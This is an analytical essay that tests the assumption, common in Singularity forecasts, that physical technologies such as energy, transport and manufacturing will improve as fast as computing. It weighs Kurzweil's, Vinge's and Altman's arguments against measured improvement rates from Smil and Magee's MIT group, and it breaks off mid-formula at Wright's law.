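# The Singularity and the Assumption That Physical Technology Will Progress as Fast as Computing

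## Background: exponential growth, Moore's law and the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for anyone to foresee or follow. Forecasts of it rely heavily on the history of computing, where performance for a given price has grown at a high and fairly steady percentage rate for more than half a century. Many of these forecasts also predict rapid change in energy, medicine, transport and manufacturing. Those predictions require the further assumption that physical technology will come to improve about as fast as information technology.

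### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, whatever that percentage is. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and a savings account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70. Both examples come from *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Felten argues that exponential growth is very common in nature and society, so finding it in computing is no great surprise. The rate, however, is surprising. Felten assumes a doubling time of 18 months, which gives 33 doublings in fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold gain. Growth of 3% a year gives a little more than a fourfold gain over the same period.

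Bill Gates appeared to hold the opposite view at a conference in 2010: "Exponential improvement–that is rare." According to Ubergizmo's *Geeks Have Been Spoiled By Moore's Law* (2010), Gates made exceptions for hard disks, fibre capacity and gene sequencing, but said energy had hardly improved at all. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Gates was using "exponential" to mean "fast". Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, assembled more than a century of data on energy technology and found gains of 3 to 13% a year, which is exponential growth but very slow compared with computing.

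The choice of axes can mislead in the same way. When Koh and Magee use a linear scale to plot the energy that storage devices hold, all the progress seems to come after about 1970. On a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line, the same data show clear gains long before that.

Sources quote yearly growth rates in two ways, and the difference is large for fast-improving technologies. The compounded rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows over a full year. If the quantity doubles every T years, its compounded rate is 2^(1/T) − 1, so a doubling time of 18 months (T = 1.5) gives 59%, which Felten rounds to 60%. The continuous rate is the slope of the line when the natural logarithm of the quantity is plotted against time. It equals ln 2 / T, or 0.693 / 1.5, which is 46%. A continuous rate k and the equivalent compounded rate r are related by r = e^k −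 1, or k = ln(1 + r).

| Doubling time | Compounded yearly rate | Continuous yearly rate | Gain over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.4 years | 3% | 3.0% | 4.4-fold |
| 7.3 years | 10% | 9.5% | 117-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 35% | 34-million-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 46% | 11-billion-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 69% | about 10^15-fold |

The two conventions give nearly the same figure for slow growth, but the difference widens as growth speeds up. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses the continuous convention and gives a range of 3 to 65% a year across the fields that researchers had measured by then. If the 65% were misread as a compounded rate, it would imply a doubling time of 17 months. The actual doubling time is 13 months, which corresponds to a compounded rate of 92% a year. Comparing a continuous rate for chips with a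 compounded rate for engines therefore understates the gap between them.

### Moore's law

The most famous of these fast rates, Moore's law, began as an argument about cost. Moore (1965) wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* as research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, when integrated circuits (many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor) went mostly into expensive machines such as missiles. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes more chips faulty, so past a certain point the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimizes this cost changes over time. Moore put it at about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that pace, it would reach 65,000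 by 1975. The evidence was limited, since Moore had drawn a line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The trend had held when Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reviewed the sixteen years since the first planar transistor of 1959. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spacings had raised density by a factor of about 32. Together these account for a 640-fold rise, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to the cleverness of designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. This was the largest of the three causes, but it was nearly used up, with perhaps another factor of four to come. Moore therefore expected the pace to slow, by the end of the decade, to a doubling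 about every two years.

People now call that revised version Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* gives it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The 18-month figure that Felten and many others use has a different origin. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). LessWrong Wiki's *Moore's law* traces the figure to David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about the overall performance of chips and not the number of components on them. The choice of period matters because, over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

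Moore's law is also not a law of physics. In the same interview, Moore called it in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and worked to do so.

### The Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in 1965, the year of Moore's first article. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

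In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that passage and gave the event the name it still has. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He used an analogy to argue that everything else would then speed up as well. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster; a superhuman mind would widen the gap again. The hardware trend bears only on when such a machine might arrive, so Vinge had only the analogy to indicate how quickly anyone could then build and test what the machine had designed.

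The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with the book *The Singularity Is Near*, which dated the Singularity to 2045. Its first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, and argued that a "law of accelerating returns" would carry the acceleration well beyond them. Kurzweil also wrote that exponential trends were reaching "the knee of the curve", the point where they become noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. A pure exponential has no such point, because where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil also claimed that the percentage growth rate is itself rising, which would be a real acceleration if true.

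In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Exponential growth never reaches such a point in finite time. The doubling time would have to keep shrinking towards zero, and Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite. Felten went further in the Princeton CITP post, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs outpaces an exponential for long. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Limits must eventually end such a rise, but Christiano asked whether the economy might first reach growth of 10% or even 100% a year, and thought that most people would call a large enough increase a Singularity, even if growth never became infinite. This sense of the word is the one worth testing. It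 requires a large rise in the growth rate, which for the physical economy has to include factories, vehicles and power stations.

By 2026 some people in the AI industry were speaking of the Singularity in the present tense, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in July of that year. Even if they are right about machine intelligence, it remains an open question whether physical technology will progress as fast as computing.

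### Information technology and physical technology

Koh and Magee sort technologies by whether they act on matter, energy or information, and by what they do to it. A blast furnace transforms matter, a truck transports it and a warehouse stores it. Engines transform energy, power grids transport it and batteries store it. Calculators, cables and magnetic disks do the same for information. In this report, "physical technology" means the matter and energy groups, whose main job is to move, transform or power matter, and "information processing" means the information group.

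Every information technology is also a physical object, so some cases are hard to classify. A chip factory, for example, makes products that process information, and computers run much of the work inside it. But its own job is to turn silicon into finished chips, so it belongs with physical technology, while the chip belongs with information technology. The chip's improvement has been one of the fastest in history, but the factory has become more expensive. Moore reported in 1975 that the cost of an electronic function had fallen several thousand-fold. In the 1997 Scientific American interview, he said that a billion-dollar factory had once seemed more than most companies could manage, and that a couple of Intel's by then cost over $2.5 billion each, which he called "absurd."

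Conservation laws give a physical reason to treat physical technology and information technology separately. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) argues that because matter and energy cannot be created from nothing, progress has to consist in doing more with what there is. Heylighen writes that the most spectacular gains of this kind have come in sending and processing information. A letter of 10,000 bytes that took a month to arrive carried about 0.03 bits per second. Transmission speed has since risen about 100-billion-fold in some 200 years, while the amount of steel needed to build a bridge has not fallen by anything close to that factor.

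### Getting better and getting more numerous

A technology can grow in two senses. Its rate of improvement is the yearly percentage gain in what it delivers per unit of cost, mass, volume or energy. Its growth in quantity is the yearly percentage rise in how much of it people build or use.

The energy needed to send one bit of information is one measure of technological improvement. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, a 2026 paper that compares technologies across several centuries, puts it at 10 joules for a Morse telegraph line of 1860, nearly all of it the bodily energy of the two operators. The paper calculates that a modern optical module uses 49 trillionths of a joule. Energy efficiency therefore improved 200-billion-fold, or about 17% a year, compounded, for more than a century and a half.

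The number of computers connected to the Internet is an example of growth in quantity. The Kurzweil Library chapter reports that only tens of thousands were connected in the mid-1980s, but that the number was doubling every year, so tens of millions were likely a decade later. Kurzweil was right that sceptics had missed this trend, but connecting a thousand times as many computers does not make any one of them better. The increase measures how fast people adopted the Internet, and adoption slows once most people who want something have it.

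Moore's own numbers combine the use of more material with improvement in the technology. Of the 65,000-fold rise in components per chip up to 1975, a factor of 20 came from using more silicon per chip, and the other factor of about 3,200 came from fitting more components onto each square millimetre. The stock of some machine can double every two years while each machine stays as good and as expensive as before, provided that someone pays for twice as many. A forecaster who shows that the stock is doubling has therefore not shown that the machine is improving at the pace of Moore's law.

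### Two questions that pull against each other

Is computing special, or did it just start improving quickly before other technologies do the same? And will physical technology come to improve as fast as computing?

Cheaper computing has not so far made other fields progress as fast as computing. In a second Princeton CITP post, Felten observed that doctors and drug researchers can use each doubling of computing power, but human health still improves more like the savings account than like Moore's law. Computing might still speed up progress in other fields once machines can do the research themselves, which is what Good and Vinge had in mind.

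The reason computing improved so fast may also be a reason to doubt that physical technology can do the same. Moore noted a small example in 1965. Nearly everything in a circuit could shrink, but inductors and large capacitors were an exception because they have to store energy in a volume, and high values require a large volume. If computing improved so fast because a bit can be as small as engineers can make it, then a field whose product is heat, thrust or tonnes of cement lacks what made that speed possible. Anyone who expects physical technology to catch up needs either an explanation of computing's success that also applies to engines, or a way for fast computing to speed up slower fields.

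## Four forms of the assumption, and who has held them

People expect physical technology to catch up with computing for different reasons. Some think that technology in general improves the way computing does. Others think that physical fields will turn into information technologies, that machine intelligence will do the research those fields need, or that robots will build more robots. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others. Slow progress in engines, for instance, is strong evidence against the idea that all technology improves like computing, but much weaker evidence against the argument that robots will multiply, which does not depend on better machines.

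### The same-rate form

1. Technology is an evolutionary process, in which each generation of tools helps people to make the next.
2. Processes of this kind improve exponentially.
3. Computing's rate of improvement is typical of technology in general, or soon will be.
4. Therefore physical technology improves, or soon will improve, about as fast as computing.

Premise 3 carries the weight. Premises 1 and 2 could both hold for a technology that improves by 3% a year.

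The law of accelerating returns comes closest to this argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution uses the more capable methods of one stage to create the next, so progress accelerates, as do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil developed the law in the 1990s and published it in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The 2001 essay asserts that the law "applies to all of technology".

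The essay includes a small mathematical model, which covers computing only. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. If N grows as e^(kt), then the logarithm of W also grows as e^(kt), apart from a constant. This is "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil prints for this case is in fact an exponential of t², which grows more slowly than his own equations imply.)

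The model works because computers help people design computers, which is why V belongs in the equation for knowledge. If V stood for the efficiency of a jet engine, most of the reason for including it would disappear, since a more efficient engine does little to help anyone design the next one. The assumption that power is proportional to knowledge matters just as much. If power grew only as the square root of knowledge, knowledge would grow as t² and power as t, and the percentage growth rate of both would fall towards zero. Kurzweil calls proportionality conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects, but his examples (circuit design, chip wiring and processor design) all come from computing.

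Kurzweil's own figures also contradict premise 3. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, growing about 7% a year, while information technologies double in power every year. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats both figures. His claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, rests on the slower one. (Smooth doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years; counting each decade at its closing rate gives 20,000.) Even the slower figure measures how quickly one basic technical approach follows another, judged from lists of historical milestones, rather than performance. The 2001 essay gives one direct measure of physical industry, labour productivity in durable goods manufacturing, which grew 6.5% a year from 1995 to 1999. Kurzweil took this as a sign that productivity was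 entering an explosive phase, but at that rate it takes 11 years to double, even with computers counted among durable goods.

In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil limited his claim to information: "It is specifically the processing and movement of information that is growing exponentially." He wrote that transport was at the top of an S-curve, a path of slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off. This is hard to reconcile with a law for "all of technology", and he later kept to the narrower version. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) states the law for "information technologies like computing". He therefore accepts premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3, and needs some other argument that progress in chips will lead to progress in engines.

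### The conversion form

A law about information technology applies to medicine or manufacturing only if those fields become information technologies. Kurzweil expects that they will.

1. Information technologies double in capability about every year.
2. Physical fields are turning into information technologies, as people learn to describe and control matter as data.
3. Once a field has turned into an information technology, everything it delivers improves at that rate, including its physical products.
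4. Therefore energy, medicine and manufacturing will come to improve about as fast as computing.

Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that information technology includes our understanding of biology and "ultimately will underlie everything of importance." In a 2008 Christian Science Monitor column, *Expect exponential progress*, he wrote that "Nanotechnology itself is an information technology" and therefore subject to the law of accelerating returns. The reasoning is that if a machine can arrange molecules according to instructions, most of a product's value lies in the instructions. On this reasoning, Kurzweil's 2005 book forecast that devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information.

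His best evidence is DNA sequencing. According to the Christian Science Monitor column, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome halfway through the fifteen-year Human Genome Project. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into 128%. The project finished early. Kurzweil reports that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has since fallen by about 99.997% from its 2005 level, a roughly 33,000-fold improvement. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys rose about 11,200-fold. Sequencing is a chemical process performed on physical samples, so in this case a laboratory technique improved faster than computing.

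Sequencing produces information, however, while a cure has to change a living body. Sequencing therefore supports premise 2 but does not test premise 3, on which this argument mainly depends.

The term "information technology" can also be defined too broadly or too narrowly. If it covers any field that depends heavily on data, then modern farming qualifies, and there is no reason to expect harvests to double every year. If it covers only fields that do double every year, premise 3 is true by definition, and nobody can tell whether a field qualifies without measuring its progress. A fair test requires classifying a field before measuring its progress. Kurzweil did classify nanotechnology in advance in 2008, along with the solar panels he expected it to transform.

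### The research form

1. Machines will do research as well as the best human scientists, and much faster.
2. The speed of thinking is what limits progress in physical technology.
3. Therefore physical technology will progress at a speed set by machine thinking, which rises with computing.

This argument does not require that engines ever improved as fast as chips, because a believer can attribute every slow trend in the historical record to slow human researchers. Good and Vinge both argued along these lines, though mostly in support of premise 1.

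Kurzweil quantified the idea by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. He concluded that for them "One year would be like a millennium." At a million times human speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is 114 years, but Kurzweil is assuming that progress is proportional to thinking time. That is a reasonable approximation for pure mathematics. But a new alloy needs time in a furnace and a new drug has to be tested in patients, and neither process speeds up because the researcher thinks faster. If waiting for tests takes up half of a project's time, even instantaneous thought would only double its speed. Premise 2 is therefore the one that needs defending, and the writer Kevin Kelly attacks it when he objects that thinking cannot replace experiments.

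Summaries of the Singularity often skip premise 2. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, with an introduction by its editor Glenn Zorpette. Without endorsing the belief, he wrote that believers expect that "cheap, mass-produced brilliance will spark explosive economic growth" (quoted in Thinking as Hobby, *IEEE on The Singularity*, 2008). His description doesn't explain how the brilliance would produce the growth. Much of the special report was about minds. The abridged version, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), concentrates on whether a machine could be conscious and whether anyone could copy a brain into a computer.

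Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a more recent and more careful version in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025. He considers what would follow if AI could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Here he mainly means research on AI itself, such as better algorithms. Later he extends the idea to physical technology, saying that perhaps people will go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonize space the next. He does not explain how anyone would build the spacecraft that quickly.

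### The replication form

1. Robots run by AI will be able to do all the work of making more robots, from mining to final assembly.
2. Without people in the loop, the stock of robots and factories can double far faster than today's economy does.
3. No shortage of energy, materials or anything else will stop the doubling until industry is many times larger.
4. Therefore physical industry itself will grow explosively.

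Altman makes this argument briefly in his essay. He imagines that people have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but that these robots can then "operate the entire supply chain". They would dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, which could build more chip plants and data centres. In that case, he writes, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different." This claim is also conditional. Altman makes only a weaker prediction outright, that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

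The replication form concerns growth in quantity. It would work even if robots never improved, so it needs no second Moore's law or brilliant discoveries in materials science. It depends mainly on premise 2, because machines already make machines. Steelworks supply the factories that make equipment for steelworks, and this loop grows by a few per cent a year with people doing much of the work. For the argument to hold, removing people must make the loop run many times faster. Altman gives no doubling time, so one has to come from estimates of robot growth. His word "entire" also matters, because a single step that still needed human workers could hold back the rest.

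Altman names intelligence and energy together as the long-standing limits on human progress and adds good governance as a further condition, so he does not claim that intelligence alone is enough. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as data centre production becomes automatic. Thinking would then be very cheap, but a physical input would still set its minimum price.

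### Extrapolating an extrapolation

The best-known general objection appeared in the *IEEE Spectrum* special report. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, accuses believers in the Singularity of extrapolating twice, first by extending Moore's law into the future and then by extending the resulting curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the study of the mind.

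One is the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann replies that more data will help little without great advances in physiology, pathology and systems biology, and that doctors already have more measurements than they can use. His argument contradicts the third premise of the conversion form, because the part of medicine that handles information speeds up but patients benefit only as fast as the rest of medicine allows.

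The other example is communication between brains and computers. People could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. From these two measurements alone, some forecasters concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored what Nordmann considers the real limit, the intense concentration a user needs to send each bit.

Nordmann partly attacks a cruder claim than the one Kurzweil made. He writes that believers "happily extrapolate the law indefinitely into the future", while the chip industry has always known that Moore's law must meet physical limits. But Kurzweil had written seven years earlier that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019". In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also insists that exponential growth is not instantaneous, compares the Internet bubble of the late 1990s with the railway frenzy of the 1830s, and says that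 growth will reach its ultimate limit when intelligence has put all the nearby matter and energy to use. Nordmann's criticism is stronger when he adds that believers take it for granted that nanotechnology will keep the exponential trend going.

Nordmann also disputes that technology has sped up at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and during her life child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, saw mainly the growth of computing. Both this comparison and Kurzweil's milestones depend on which inventions one lists. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Kurzweil seems to have picked his examples and left out the many technologies that did not follow his law. Kurzweil did discuss at least one of them, transport, in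 the exchange with Lanier.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected more briefly in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." This is an unfair criticism of Kurzweil's views on AI, because he had called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and written at length about software. It is a much fairer criticism of his views on physical technology. The Christian Science Monitor column, published two months earlier, promises that growth in computing speed "will unlock a solution to global warming", but the solution it describes depends on nanotechnology.

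### New paradigms when old ones stall

Kurzweil's standard answer to the objection that exponential trends run out is that new methods replace old ones. In his account, each method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve. As it levels off, engineers look harder for a replacement, which starts an S-curve of its own, and the sequence of curves keeps rising exponentially. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and identified five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and transistors then replaced them. He predicted that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits.

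No evidence could refute this reply in its bare form. If a technology stalls for thirty years, a defender can say that the next paradigm has not arrived yet. Someone who decides afterwards what counts as a paradigm can also divide almost any history into a series of S-curves. But Kurzweil added details that make the reply testable, at least for computing.

Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay that the time computing took to double in speed per dollar had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to two years around mid-century and one year by 2001, and that it would keep falling. His later figures contradict this. In his 2024 book, he reports an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, or a doubling about every sixteen months. Doubling every year for 18 years would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, some 23 times more. In his 2008 column, he forecast a billionfold gain in 25 years, which requires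 a doubling every ten months. At sixteen months, the gain by 2033 will be about 440,000-fold. Computing has continued to improve exponentially, at 68% a year, as he predicted, but his prediction that the growth rate would keep rising has failed so far.

The handover to the sixth paradigm is also late. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but in 2024 he still described transistors reaching their physical limits, and new technologies succeeding them, as future events. The term "paradigm" is loose enough that a defender might count memory chips with stacked layers as the sixth.

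In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, written for the website Edge, Kurzweil adds that by the time a paradigm nears its limit, the next one is generally already in niche use, as transistors were in portable radios around 1960. One can test this claim on a physical technology that has stalled by checking whether a successor is already in use somewhere.

Even if a new technology always replaces one that levels off, that does not determine how fast the field improves. A series of S-curves can rise at 5% a year or at 68%, and Koh and Magee's century of slow gains in energy technology includes many changes of method. The reply therefore answers Nordmann's objection to extending a trend into the future, but not his objection to extending it to other fields. Kurzweil's examples of one paradigm replacing another all come from computing.

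Kurzweil had to apply the idea outside computing when he discussed transport with Lanier. He said transport was under little pressure to find a new paradigm because communication technology was meeting most of the needs that people used to travel for. If he was right, demand for travel should have weakened as communication improved, but airlines carried far more passengers in 2019 than in 2001. He also said he expected new paradigms in transport, but did not name one or give a date.

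## How fast different technologies have improved

The same-rate form of the assumption combines the claim that technologies in general improve exponentially with the claim that they do so about as fast as computing, or soon will. Several research groups have collected enough data on past progress to test both claims.

### Energy, materials and transport

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and materials, argued in "Moore's Curse" (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2015) that rapid progress in electronics has led people to wrongly expect the same elsewhere, from hypersonic aircraft to 3D-printed kidneys. He calculated long-run rates of improvement for technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport.

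| Measure | Period | Change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US maize yield | since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Steam turbogenerators of 1900 against combined-cycle plants of 2000 | 1900–2000 | 1.8% |
| Indoor light per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Outdoor light per watt | 1881–2014 | 3.1% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
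| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

He concludes that most gains in these fields run at 1.5 to 3% a year, an order of magnitude below Moore's law. His figures for Moore's law (46%) and travel (5.6%, from a 25-fold rise in speed over 58 years) are both continuous rates, so they can be compared directly. The gap is wider than he says, since 46% is 15 to 30 times the rate of most gains.

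The obvious weakness is that Smil picked the examples himself. A better test needs many technologies and a single method for all of them.

### Thirty measured fields

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues have done much of this work. They divide technology into "domains", each a set of devices that perform one general function using one recognizable body of knowledge. Incandescent bulbs and LEDs both produce light but rely on different physics, so they are separate domains.

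Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe the procedure. The researchers choose a measure of performance that reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They collect values of it over many years, and then fit the curve

q = q₀ e^(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance at time t, q₀ is performance at a reference time t₀, and k, which appears in the exponent, is the continuous rate of improvement. This is the generalized Moore's law, which holds that each technology improves by a constant percentage a year, although the percentage differs between technologies.

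Work by Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), reported in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, supplied improvement rates for 28 technology domains. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the data in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, along with two later additions, permanent magnets and hybrid maize. Exponential curves fit the data well, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounting for at least 73% of the variation in every domain and more than 90% in most.

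The annual improvement rates that Basnet and Magee gave range from 3% for electric motors to 65% for optical-fibre communication. Hybrid maize improved more slowly, at 1.2% a year. That figure comes from *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), in which Maryam Barry, Triulzi and Magee combined field trials described in patents with yields from US states. It covers a later period than Smil's 2% and suggests that, if anything, his estimate for maize was too high.

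*A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (Benson, Sumanth and Colling, 2018) applied the same kind of regression to freight, which it measured in tonne-kilometres per dollar of operating cost. The table combines its results with some of the MIT domains.

| Technology | Measure | Years of data | Continuous rate | Compounded rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
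| Optical-fibre communication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65.1% | 92% | 1.1 years |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 7.3% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 12 years |
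| Air freight | tonne-km per dollar | 1954–2004 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 13 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Ocean freight | tonne-km per dollar | 1954–2004 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Rail freight | tonne-km per dollar | 1890–2001 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Trucking | tonne-km per dollar | 1947–2001 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 116 years |

The freight paper's abstract gives 2.6% for ocean shipping, but its table gives 2.1%. The freight figures reflect fuel prices and government policy as well as engineering.

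Over a couple of decades these differences become huge. Suppose one technology improves at a continuous rate of 36% a year, like processors, and another at 3%, like electric motors. After 20 years the first is e^(0.36 × 20) = 1,339 times better and the second e^(0.03 × 20) = 1.8 times better. The second would need 240 years to improve as much as the first did in 20.

A few physical technologies did keep pace with chips, and they are the best evidence for the same-rate form. LEDs improved at 36.2% a year and 3D printing at 37.6%. Photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, managed 24%. However, the first two figures owe a lot to the choice of measure. The LED series tracks light per lamp, so a bigger lamp counts as a better one. The measure for 3D printing multiplies speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. When quantities multiply,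 their growth rates add up, so a printer that got better by 7.5% a year in each of these five respects would score about 37.6% overall. The series also has only five data points. (Transistors per chip has a similar flaw, since part of the rise came from larger chips.)

Another problem is that Magee's group fits the line only to record-breaking values. That makes sense for measuring what the best available device can do. But a technology that stops setting records adds no new points, so its measured rate of improvement doesn't change. For example, the rate for aircraft, measured as passengers carried multiplied by speed, is 12.2% a year, based on a series that ends in 1975.

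### Estimates for 1,757 fields

The thirty domains cover less than 15% of US patents, and nobody has long performance records for most other technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) therefore estimates rates from patents instead.

Singh and colleagues began with about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which examiners had sorted under both an American and an international classification. They treated the overlap between one class from each system as a domain. For instance, patents in both the American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines form one domain. They discarded overlaps that were no larger than chance would produce or that held fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

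The next step was to calculate how central each patent is. Patents cite earlier patents, and a central patent lies on many of the citation paths that connect others. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and citing habits vary between fields, so the researchers compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network. This gave a centrality between 0 and 1. They then used the thirty measured domains to find how a domain's average centrality, X, relates to its rate of improvement, K:

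K = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × e^(σ²/2)

The second factor corrects for fitting the logarithm of the rate rather than the rate itself. An increase of 0.1 in average centrality multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9. In earlier work, the correlation between centrality and the logarithm of the measured rate was about 0.8, which is strong but leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained.

The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, but a few very fast domains raise it. More than 60% of domains improve at less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% at less than 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that the paper uses for integrated circuits.

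All of the twenty fastest-improving domains involve software, whereas the slowest include candles, handles, tow hitches and hammocks. Of the 174 domains in computing and communications, 106 (61%) are improving faster than chips, compared with about 6% of all other domains. Rates can also differ widely within one product. Singh and colleagues estimate that software for monitoring and controlling combustion engines improves by 175.9% a year, while the engines improve by 14%.

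The extreme figures deserve little trust. These are continuous rates too, so 228.8% means an almost tenfold improvement every year, or more than eight-billion-fold in a decade. The fastest of the thirty domains used to calibrate the formula improved at 65%, so anything above that is an extrapolation. For many domains, it is also unclear what is supposed to be improving. The paper gives pharmaceuticals a rate of 7.1%, for example, but notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over time in clinical medicine.

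The formula cannot produce a rate of zero or below, so it would miss a technology that had stalled. It also seems to overestimate how fast slow technologies improve. Triulzi and Magee list measured rates beside estimates from a close variant of the formula, and the estimates are too high for all seven of the slowest domains. For electric motors the estimate is 7.7% and the measured rate is 3.1%, and for hybrid maize they are 4.8% and 1.2%. This probably explains why only 134 of the 1,757 domains have estimates below 5%, even though Smil found many important technologies improving that slowly. The estimate for electronic computation is also about three times the measured rate. The method therefore ranks fields better than it estimates their rates, but the ranking is enough to show that computing is unusual.

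### Whether a slow technology can speed up

A defender of the same-rate form could accept all these figures and reply that a slow technology need not stay slow. The generalized Moore's law cannot settle this, since time is the only variable in it. Its main rival gives people more influence over the rate. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units people have made:

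c = Bx^(−w)

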